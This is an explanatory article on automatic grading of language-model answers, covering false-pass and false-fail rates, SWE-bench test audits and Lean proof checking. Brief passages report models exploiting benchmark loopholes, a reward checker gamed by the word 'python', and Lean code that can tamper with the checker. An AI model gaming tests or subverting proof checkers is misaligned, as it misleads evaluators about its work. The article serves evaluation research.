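# Grading language-model answers with a chain of automatic checks: running tests, checking proofs, grounding in supplied context and asking again

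## What an automatic check reports, and the two ways it can be wrong

Automatic grading of language-model answers means using a program, rather than a person, to decide whether each answer is right. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to questions in prose, code or mathematics. It replies much faster than anyone can read, and its replies tend to look plausible whether or not they are correct. Cook observes in *Automation and Validation* that a model whose work is right nine times in ten is very valuable to anyone who can identify the wrong answers. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, suggests that automated tests may help most where an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources.

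Suppose a library gives a model its lending rules and asks for a short program that works out the fine on a late book, plus a sentence explaining the rule. (The fine is 20 cents a day after three days' grace, and never more than $10.) The answer comes back and looks fine. Nobody has an hour to go through it. Four kinds of check could take a person's place:

- Run the program. A test script feeds it some numbers of days and compares the fines with ones that somebody worked out beforehand, such as nothing for two days and $10 for a year.
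- Prove something about it. Someone writes a property in a formal language, for instance that the fine never exceeds $10, and the model supplies a proof. A proof assistant (a program such as Lean, which goes through every step) accepts or rejects that proof.
- Compare the explanation with the library's rules. NIST (2026) describes a tool of this kind, which isolates every claim in an answer and looks for support in the source that the answer cites.
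- Ask again. The same model answers the same question twenty more times, and a script counts how many of the new programs give the same fine for a book 45 days late.

Here, a "check" is an automatic procedure that takes an answer and returns pass, fail or no verdict. A "grader" is anything that gives a verdict, including people and models acting as judges.

### What each check tests in place of correctness

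The library wants a program that charges every borrower what the rules say. None of the four checks tests for that directly.

Running the program checks whether its outputs match known results on a finite list of inputs. If the program mishandles the fourth day and no test covers that day, it still passes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives this warning even about the test suites that its experiments treat as error-free.

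The proof assistant checks whether the formal statement follows. If that statement says a program never charges more than $10, a program that always returns zero satisfies it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof step, certifies the formal statement but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Cook thinks someone proving the wrong thing is far more likely than a proof assistant accepting an invalid proof.

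Comparing the explanation with the rules checks only whether the supplied text supports it. If the library supplied last year's rules, a faithful explanation of them passes the check but misinforms borrowers.

Asking again tests whether the model's answers agree with each other, so a misreading that the model repeats in nineteen of twenty answers passes easily. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the model's most common answer was wrong on 25.85% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 73.33% of those in the harder AIME 2024.

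The gap between what an automatic check measures and the quality it stands in for also affects what people choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and asks them to decide explicitly, as a step in the design, whether to automate.

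### Right answers and the reference standard

Before counting a check's mistakes, somebody has to decide which answers are right, and that depends on what the person using the grade wants to assess. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct final answer through flawed steps. Passing that answer is correct if the grade concerns only the final answer, but a mistake if it concerns the reasoning.

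Nobody can consult that criterion directly either, so evaluators compare the check with a reference standard, a better judgement that takes more resources, such as a panel of experts or a test suite many times larger. The term comes from medicine. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* recounts that writers there increasingly prefer it to "gold standard" because the accepted standard was sometimes doubtful. Reference standards for language-model answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, but failed a larger test suite. Only about half of those programs were really wrong. The larger suite had rejected the other half by mistake, and a naive count would have recorded them as errors by the original tests. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* models the same effect for medical tests and finds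 that a less accurate standard sharply lowers a test's measured accuracy.

### False pass, false fail and no verdict

A false pass is a wrong answer that a check accepts. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A false fail is a right answer that a check rejects, as when a program that compares text turns down "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and the false-fail rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. (Much of the literature calls these the false-positive and false-negative rates.)

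The same check can have very different false-pass and false-fail rates. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker that matched answers by rule on MATH-500 had no false passes and a 10.4% false-fail rate. A language model doing the same job had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-fail rate of 16.2%.

Small decisions in building a check greatly change these rates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured false passes on sets of answers known to be wrong, tightening the checks step by step. A mathematics check that graded the first number in the response accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring an explicit marker before the final answer cut that to 28, and stricter number matching cut it to zero. For code, a check based on printed output passed 55 of 100 wrong programs, one based on the returned value passed 26, and hidden tests caught the rest. Zero out of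 120 is compatible with a small positive rate, and stricter matching can cause more false fails.

Published error rates often leave the denominator unclear. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported on an audit by the company Datacurve of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks from real code repositories. The audit found that the benchmark's tests "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time". This sounds like a share of the wrong implementations, but it could also be a share of all the runs in the audit. In that case, if half of the runs were wrong, the false-pass rate would be 17%.

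Sometimes a check cannot run or does not finish. The result is then neither a pass nor a fail, though many systems record it as a fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes software environments so hard to set up that the tests fail whatever the model wrote. A proof assistant that runs out of time also leaves the answer unjudged. Recording such cases as fails marks the model down for faults in the checking setup, and dropping them without saying so can inflate its score if the hard questions are the ones that time out. It is safest to report them as a third number, alongside passes and fails.

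### How far to believe a pass

The probability that an answer is right, given that it passed the check, depends on the share of answers that were right before checking as well as on the check's two error rates. The same is true of medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes a prostate-cancer test that is positive for about 86% of patients with the disease, and warns against concluding that a positive result almost certainly means cancer. The probability of cancer after a positive result also depends on how common the disease is.

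Write $r$ for the share of answers that are right, $\alpha$ for the false-pass rate and $\beta$ for the false-fail rate. Right answers that pass make up $r(1-\beta)$ of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-r)\alpha$. The precision of a pass is the share of passed answers that are in fact right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r(1-\beta)}{r(1-\beta) + (1-r)\alpha}$$

If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a check with a 20% false-pass rate and a 5% false-fail rate rejects 30 of the right answers and passes the other 570. It also passes 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so 570 of its 650 passes, or 87.7%, are right. The other 12.3% are wrong. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, call this error rate among accepted answers selective risk.

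Now keep the check as it is and give it worse answers:

| Right answers among 1,000 | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| 600 | 570 | 80 | 87.7% |
| 300 | 285 | 140 | 67.1% |
| 100 | 95 | 180 | 34.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 196 | 8.8% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, here 4.75, whatever the odds were beforehand. Odds of 3 to 2 become about 7 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 become only about 1 to 2. So a check that is good enough for easy questions can be close to useless on questions the model rarely gets right, which are often the ones people most want checked.

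It also follows that the false-pass rate does most of the work. With 600 right answers, halving it to 10% raises precision from 87.7% to 93.4%, while removing every false fail gets only to 88.2%. For 99% precision the false-pass rate would have to be about 1.4%, and with 100 right answers in 1,000, about 0.1%. (A second check can help to get there, to the extent that the two do not fail on the same answers.)

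All this assumes that the check's error rates stay the same when the answers change. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating the corresponding rates of a medical test as stable for practical purposes. That assumption seems much less safe for language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader, working without an answer key, whose false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The grader also failed 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

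Unit tests are small automatic tests of a program's behaviour. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that programs that pass unit tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the false-pass rate rises with the model's capability. Both can be true, because the first result is a share of passing programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. A stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

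### Which error costs more

A benchmark score is usually the share of answers that pass. In the example the score is 65% although only 60% of the answers are right, because there are 80 false passes and only 30 false fails. At these error rates the two kinds of mistake cancel when 80% of the answers are right. Below that the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. When 90% are right, for example, the score is 87.5%. So false fails matter more as models improve. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example. Progress on that benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew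 the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests let incomplete work pass. An evaluator who knows both error rates can partly correct a score for them.

Choosing among candidates is different. Here a system draws many answers to one question and submits one that passes. Stroebl and colleagues argue that false fails matter less in this setting, since the system can draw again, while false passes put a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of computing removes. Iyengar gives the formula for independent draws when the system picks at random among those that pass. With $s$ for the share of draws that pass, the chance of submitting a right answer after $N$ draws is

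$$\text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

If each draw has a 60% chance of being right, the check above gives 57% success with one draw, 77% with two and 87% with five, and never more than 87.7%. On a question where each draw has a 10% chance, the ceiling is 34.5%. When a check has no false passes, the only effect of false fails is to require more draws. This check does have false passes, so a false-fail rate of 50% would lower the ceiling on the easier question from 87.7% to 78.9%.

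Stroebl and colleagues also gave one point for a right program and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed. They found that the best number of draws was often below ten, even if computing were free, and could be zero for a weak model. The precision figures explain why. At 87.7%, submitting a passed answer is worthwhile on average if the penalty for a wrong one is less than about seven times the reward for a right one. At 34.5%, the penalty must be less than about half the reward.

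Training uses the verdict as a reward and adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. The key quantity is $J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$, which is 0.75 for the check in the example. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that random errors mostly slow learning when $J$ is above zero, but that more computing will not make training work when $J$ is zero or below. It also concludes that false passes tend to do more damage than false fails at the same $J$. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training reached a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when the errors were mostly false fails and 14.6 when they were mostly false passes.

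That difference is modest, and models can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of question groups, and the model still scored within about one percentage point of clean training, though their confidence intervals allow a larger loss. A false pass that the model can learn to produce is more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic task where the checker wrongly rewarded responses for containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. No false fail in their survey did comparable harm, although correcting the naturally occurring false fails of one rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

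In release decisions, which error is worse depends on what is being released. If it is a single answer, such as the library's program or a piece of medical advice, a false pass puts a mistake into use, while a false fail only sends the work to a person. Luo and colleagues start from this asymmetry in finance, healthcare and law. If it is a model, a false fail can be the worse error. OpenAI uses benchmark results in deployment and safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In a test for a dangerous capability, a false fail makes the model look safer than it is, so an evaluator should prefer a check that errs towards passing, whereas a check on the library's program should err towards failing.

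## Running the answer against tests

A short script and a few known fines are enough to test the library's program. Most of the evidence about how well such tests grade comes from larger jobs, in which a model repairs or extends an existing software project. The best-known benchmark for this is SWE-bench, released in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer has already resolved by submitting a patch (a set of code changes) and some tests. The benchmark uses those tests to grade the patches that models write. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which engineers screened for quality. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

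### From patch to verdict

The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the human patch. It usually works as an agent, which means that it can open files and run commands, and at the end it hands over a patch. Grading then takes six steps:

1. The grading program starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the old version of the code and the software it depends on.
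2. It applies the model's patch.
3. It adds the test files from the human developer's pull request (the package of changes that the developer submitted to the project).
4. It runs those test files, which print a long text log.
5. A small parser goes through the log and picks out the name and result of each test.
6. The program compares the results with two lists. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they show whether it breaks anything else.

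The patch passes only if every test on both lists passes, so a single failure among hundreds of tests is enough to reject it. However, the project's other test files never run, so the check can miss failures there. Both lists were compiled by running the tests with and without the human patch, and a test counts only if the human patch passes it.

### A wrong patch that passes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database, so that the password is sent in an environment variable (a named setting that one program passes to another). Environment variables have to be text, so the human patch first converts the password to text. The accompanying test checks that the password arrives, using the password "secret", which is already text.

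Twenty-five patches from leading agents, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard, left out the conversion and passed. They produce an error if a settings file gives the password as a number, such as 123456. An added test with a numeric password rejects them.

It seems fairer to call the patch wrong than to call the new test too strict, because the crash is real and one short function call would avoid it. But the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the verdict rests on a requirement that nobody wrote down. Every study of this kind has the same difficulty.

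### Why tests for one fix separate patches poorly

A developer who submits tests with a patch wants to confirm that the patch works. The developer has little reason to write tests that rule out other, faulty fixes, since nobody has proposed any. A benchmark then runs the same tests on hundreds of patches that the developer did not consider.

Some of the code that matters may never run. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, give an example, again from Django. A function called `escape()` had to produce its output in a new format, and a second function, `urlize()`, reads that output and turns web addresses into links. The human patch changed both functions. One agent changed only `escape()`, which left `urlize()` expecting the old format, and passed, because no test went as far as the links. Programmers measure this kind of gap with coverage, the share of lines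 that the tests execute. In the 211 tasks for which Li and colleagues ended up adding tests, the original tests executed an average of 40.8% of the lines in the code around the fix. (Those tasks had weak tests by selection, so the figure for the whole benchmark is probably higher.)

Even tests that run every line of a program can miss a fault. If the library's test ran the program for a book 45 days late and checked only that the result was a number, it might run every line but would accept any fine. The password test runs the faulty line, but with an input that hides the fault. A Django test for splitting a long list into pages has a similar weakness. The fix was supposed to return page objects with their own functions, but the test converts the result to a plain list and checks the contents, so a patch that returns raw data also passes.

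The second weakness seems to be the more common one. Yu, Cao and colleagues added tests to SWE-bench Verified in stages and counted the tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed. A first batch of generated tests did so in 190 tasks. Adding tests aimed at lines that had not yet run raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at faulty behaviour raised it to 251. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by hand in 77 tasks:

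| Weakness in the original tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 |
| Some paths through the patched code never run | 15 |
| Weak checks on the result | 13 |
| Surroundings too clean, such as no password already set | 6 |

Li and colleagues found these weaknesses with mutation testing, which introduces small errors into a correct program and checks whether any test fails. Their tool, STING, starts from the human patch and makes small changes by rule, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It also has a language model write subtly wrong versions. In 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%, at least one altered version passed all the original tests.

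That number needs some care. Nearly all of the 385 tasks depend on versions that a language model wrote, and a model also helped to filter out versions that behave exactly like the original. Any harmless rewrite that slipped through would inflate the count. It is also a count of tasks with a hole in their tests, and agents may rarely make the mistake in question. (A system that draws many candidates until one passes is more likely to find the hole.)

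### How many passing patches are wrong

The easiest way to find wrong answers that passed is to run more of the tests that already exist. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran three agents' 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified against all of each project's test files, instead of only those from the pull request. Sixty-eight patches, or 7.8%, failed a test that the human patch passes. The agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

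These rejections are hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. Wang and colleagues also ran the relevant tests 20 times with the human patch to remove any that fail at random, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces.

A patch can pass every test the developers wrote and still be wrong, so catching the mistake takes new tests. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which prompts a language model with the human patch and the agent's patch to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference in behavior isn't always a mistake, though. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. For the other 51, neither the issue nor the project's code settled what the program should do.

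Counting only the definite errors, including those that the developers' tests had caught, they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong as well, the same calculation would give about 31%. (Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of patches that are wrong, which is a misreading.)

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also had a language model, GPT-4o, write extra tests, and looked for cases where the human-written patch and an agent's patch gave different results. One such case came from Seaborn, a plotting library, where a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both the x and y data. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when values were missing from x alone. Two of the researchers, each with four years' experience in software testing, reviewed each discrepancy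 and had to agree on whether the original tests were at fault.

Researchers report 345 patches that wrongly passed, 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection, and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. New tests caught 92 of the patches in Verified, and the researchers found the rest by correcting how the benchmark reads its logs.

SWE-ABS, which has the same first author as UTBoost, tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. Yu, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for the code that the fix affects, then write wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then write more tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.78%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which took it from first place to fifth.

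Whether so many rejections are justified depends on whether the new tests are right. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, the tests required something specific to the human patch. One of these tasks concerned a crash when pytest, a testing tool, displays certain values. The human patch shortened the displayed value to 42 characters, and a generated test rejected anything longer, although the issue specified no limit. The researchers corrected such tests and kept them. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

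They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with over-strict tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found faulty logic in 47 and an incomplete fix in 35. Yu, Cao and colleagues later revised these counts to 46 and 29 in slides for the ICML 2026 conference. Neither breakdown has a category for correct patches, so they give little idea of how many rejections were mistakes.

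Li and colleagues were more selective about which tests to keep. Each test had to pass with the human patch and fail with at least one altered version that had passed the original tests. It also had to keep passing when they rewrote the human patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or splitting a compound condition. A language model then screened out tests that still seemed tied to the human patch. Of 1,316 candidate tests, 1,014 remained. Adding them lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The researchers examined 66 of the 329 rejections and judged every patch invalid. Even if all those judgements were correct, a sample of 66 is compatible with a wrong-rejection rate of up to about 4.5%.

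| Added tests | Passing patches re-graded | Rejected | How the researchers checked the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' other tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 20 runs with the human patch |
| UTBoost (Yu, Zhu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) | Review of each discrepancy by two authors |
| STING (Li and colleagues) | about 3,850 | 329 (8.5%) | Three automatic conditions, then a review of 66 rejections |
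| SWE-ABS (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | Inspection of all 500 tasks, with corrections in 53 |

The agents differ from row to row, but one appears in three of these comparisons. It led the leaderboard when the SWE-ABS team collected its patches, and it originally passed 394 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's tests reject 5 of its patches, STING's reject 32 and SWE-ABS's reject 83.

The gap between 32 and 83 could mean that SWE-ABS finds more mistakes, or that its tests require more than the issues justify. Probably both are true. Wang and colleagues could not decide two thirds of the cases they inspected, whereas the STING and SWE-ABS teams reached a firm verdict on nearly all of theirs. This is partly because those two teams had tried to remove tests tied to the human patch, which PatchDiff does not do. But every generated test in these studies uses the human patch as its reference,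 and a reviewer who knows that a patch differs from it may lean towards calling the patch wrong. The reviewers had also built the tools. It would help if outside engineers judged a sample of rejected patches without knowing which tests the patches had failed.

All of these percentages are shares of passing patches, so they measure the precision of a pass. The false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, is higher. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and of the 15,000 attempts, 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. If the 2,184 rejections by SWE-ABS are correct, there were at most 6,143 wrong patches, and the original tests accepted at least 36% of them. The more cautious count of 1,683 rejections gives about 30%. The original tests therefore caught no more than about two thirds of the wrong patches, but a pass was still right about 80% of the time because most of the agents' patches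 were correct.

Passing answers from weaker models appear to be somewhat less reliable. Yu, Cao and colleagues also re-graded 29 models, all using the same simple agent. SWE-ABS rejected 21% to 24% of the passing patches from the four highest-scoring models, and mostly 24% to 30% of those from the rest. Stroebl and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern with unit tests.

Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. In 97 of 150 sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks (64.7%), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. The share for SWE-bench Verified was 50.2%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the sample includes only tasks that some agent had passed, while the 50.2% is a share of all 500 Verified tasks. But they are little evidence that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro are much stronger.

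### Right patches that fail

Adding tests doesn't help when the original tests reject a correct patch, and the new tests can wrongly reject other correct patches. Evidence of such errors comes mainly from human audits. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one task was to make Pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human developer chose and that doesn't appear in the task description. If a working patch has no function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests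 in the file can run, so the patch is marked as failing.

In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide, covering things the description left out. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. All these percentages apply to tasks that a strong model found difficult, and over-strict tests are probably rarer in the rest of the benchmark.

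Over-strict tests also favour a model that can reproduce the human fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. One Django task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a reference to the parameter in later versions of Django. In such cases, a pass may reflect the model's training data more than its ability to solve the problem.

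OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, after scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own view before looking at the automatic analysis.

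The faults fell mainly into four categories:

- Over-strict tests require details that the prompt never specifies.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete fixes pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

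Only low coverage produces false passes. The others mostly cause right, or at least reasonable, patches to fail.

The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation lies between the two. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so the disagreement seems to have been mostly about what was wrong and how serious it was. The two reviews' categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. One likely reason is that a missing test, unlike an over-strict one, produces no error message for an investigator to find.

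Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%. This matters most for low coverage, because a search that relies partly on records of failed attempts will tend to miss tests that are too easy to pass. SWE-ABS exposed wrong passes in 97 of the 150 tasks it sampled from the same benchmark (65%), far more than 9.4%. However, the two counts use different thresholds. SWE-ABS counts a task if one patch is rejected, while OpenAI was looking for faults serious enough to make a task unusable.

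OpenAI's figures contain another sign of false passes. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound, yet the best score was 80.3%. At least 7 to 14 points of that score must come from tasks that reviewers judged broken. On those tasks, the model may have passed a low-coverage test, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix, and the score does not distinguish between these.

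### Logs, machines and loopholes

Even good tests can give a wrong verdict if the software around them fails. SWE-bench reads each project's test log with a parser, a short set of text-matching rules that averages 23 lines of code per project. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that the parser often misread test names. In one Django task, the log prints a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name.

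Parsing errors affected the lists of required tests in 54.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 54.2% of those in Verified. Most did not change the verdict. But when the grading program misses a test, a patch that breaks it can pass, and correcting the parser exposed 64 patches that had wrongly passed in Lite and 79 in Verified. The correction required fewer resources than generating tests, and in Verified it uncovered nearly as many wrong passes.

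Test results can also depend on the machine. OpenAI notes that some of the original SWE-bench tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. Other tests are flaky, meaning they give different results on repeated runs of the same code. To filter these out, Wang and colleagues ran each PatchDiff-generated test 20 times with each patch and kept it only if one patch passed every time and the other failed at least once. A simpler safeguard is to run the human patch in the same container just before grading. If it fails, the setup is at fault and the model's patch should get no verdict. Li and colleagues follow a similar rule with their altered programs, setting aside any run that ends in a timeout or an environment error.

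Models also sometimes pass by exploiting a loophole in the benchmark instead of doing the task, as VentureBeat reported of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

### Tests written for grading

Many of these problems arise because the tests were originally written for another purpose. A benchmark can instead use tests written for grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one such benchmark, DeepSWE, from Datacurve. It has 113 new tasks in 91 projects, and each task comes with a hand-written program that checks the software's behavior rather than its implementation, so a patch that names its functions differently from the reference solution should pass.

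The Datacurve audit behind the 8.5% figure for SWE-Bench Pro also covered DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, DeepSWE's tests accepted wrong patches 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time, compared with 24% of correct ones for SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, the samples are small, and the judge model can make mistakes. It is still believable that DeepSWE's tests make fewer errors, because its task writers could decide what each task required and then write the description and tests to match. Someone has to do that work for every task, which is probably why DeepSWE has only 113. Hand-written tests also leave out much of what a project's maintainers care about, and maintainers reject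 some patches that pass every test.

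## Checking a formal proof

Tests try a program on a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input at once. In Lean, with the fine in cents, stating and proving the library's $10 limit takes two lines:

```lean
theorem fine_cap (days : Nat) : min (20 * (days - 3)) 1000 ≤ 1000 :=
  Nat.min_le_right (20 * (days - 3)) 1000
```

The first line states that, for any number of days, the smaller of two amounts (20 cents for each day after the third, and 1,000 cents) is at most 1,000 cents. Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so `days - 3` is zero for the first three days. The second line proves the statement by applying an existing Lean theorem, that the smaller of two numbers is never more than the second one. The proof doesn't show that the formula matches the library's rules or its program.

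### How the kernel checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. The number 1000 has the type `Nat`, for natural number. Lean treats a statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like type checking in an ordinary programming language, where a compiler reports an error if a function that should return a number returns text.

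For the example, the kernel does three things:

1. It looks up the library fact `Nat.min_le_right`, whose type is `min a b ≤ b` for any natural numbers `a` and `b`.
2. It checks that `20 * (days - 3)` and `1000` are natural numbers and puts them in place of `a` and `b`. This gives the proof term the type `min (20 * (days - 3)) 1000 ≤ 1000`.
3. It compares that type with the statement. The two are the same, so it accepts the proof.

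If the statement had ended in 900, the types would differ and the kernel would reject the proof. A longer proof is a term made of many smaller terms, and the kernel checks each one the same way. It also does some calculation, since it has to treat `2 + 2` and `4` as the same number.

People and models rarely write these terms by hand. They mostly write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "try arithmetic", and Lean runs the tactics to construct the term. A buggy tactic or a model's wild guess can waste time, but the kernel still has to accept the resulting term. A proof assistant is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and according to Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness because the kernel checks the term.

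This matters more now that models write proofs so long that nobody is going to read them through to look for gaps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

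A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean builds the file. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to add notation and tactics, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that such code can also change what later lines mean, or write to the disk and tamper with Lean itself. A grader therefore needs both a correct kernel and confirmation that the kernel checked the submitted proof of the intended statement.

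### From a successful build to a replay

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. How strict a check is needed depends on whether the proof is honest, meaning that its writer is trying to produce a valid proof but may make mistakes, or possibly malicious, meaning that it may contain code designed to mislead. An earlier version recommended the strictest check, a tool called Comparator, only for high-risk uses such as prize competitions. The newest version recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, and the manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

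The most basic check is a successful build. If Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside the theorem, or a command-line build finishes without errors or warnings, the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and everything it imports. This rules out an unfinished proof of this theorem and accidental bugs in tactics, but not gaps in the imported files or an axiom that someone has secretly added.

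The next check is to list the theorem's axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and any others need an explanation. A common one is `sorryAx`, which comes from `sorry`, the placeholder Lean users write for a missing proof so that they can carry on with the rest. A theorem that relies on an imported result with such a gap still gets its blue check marks, but `sorryAx` appears in its list of axioms.

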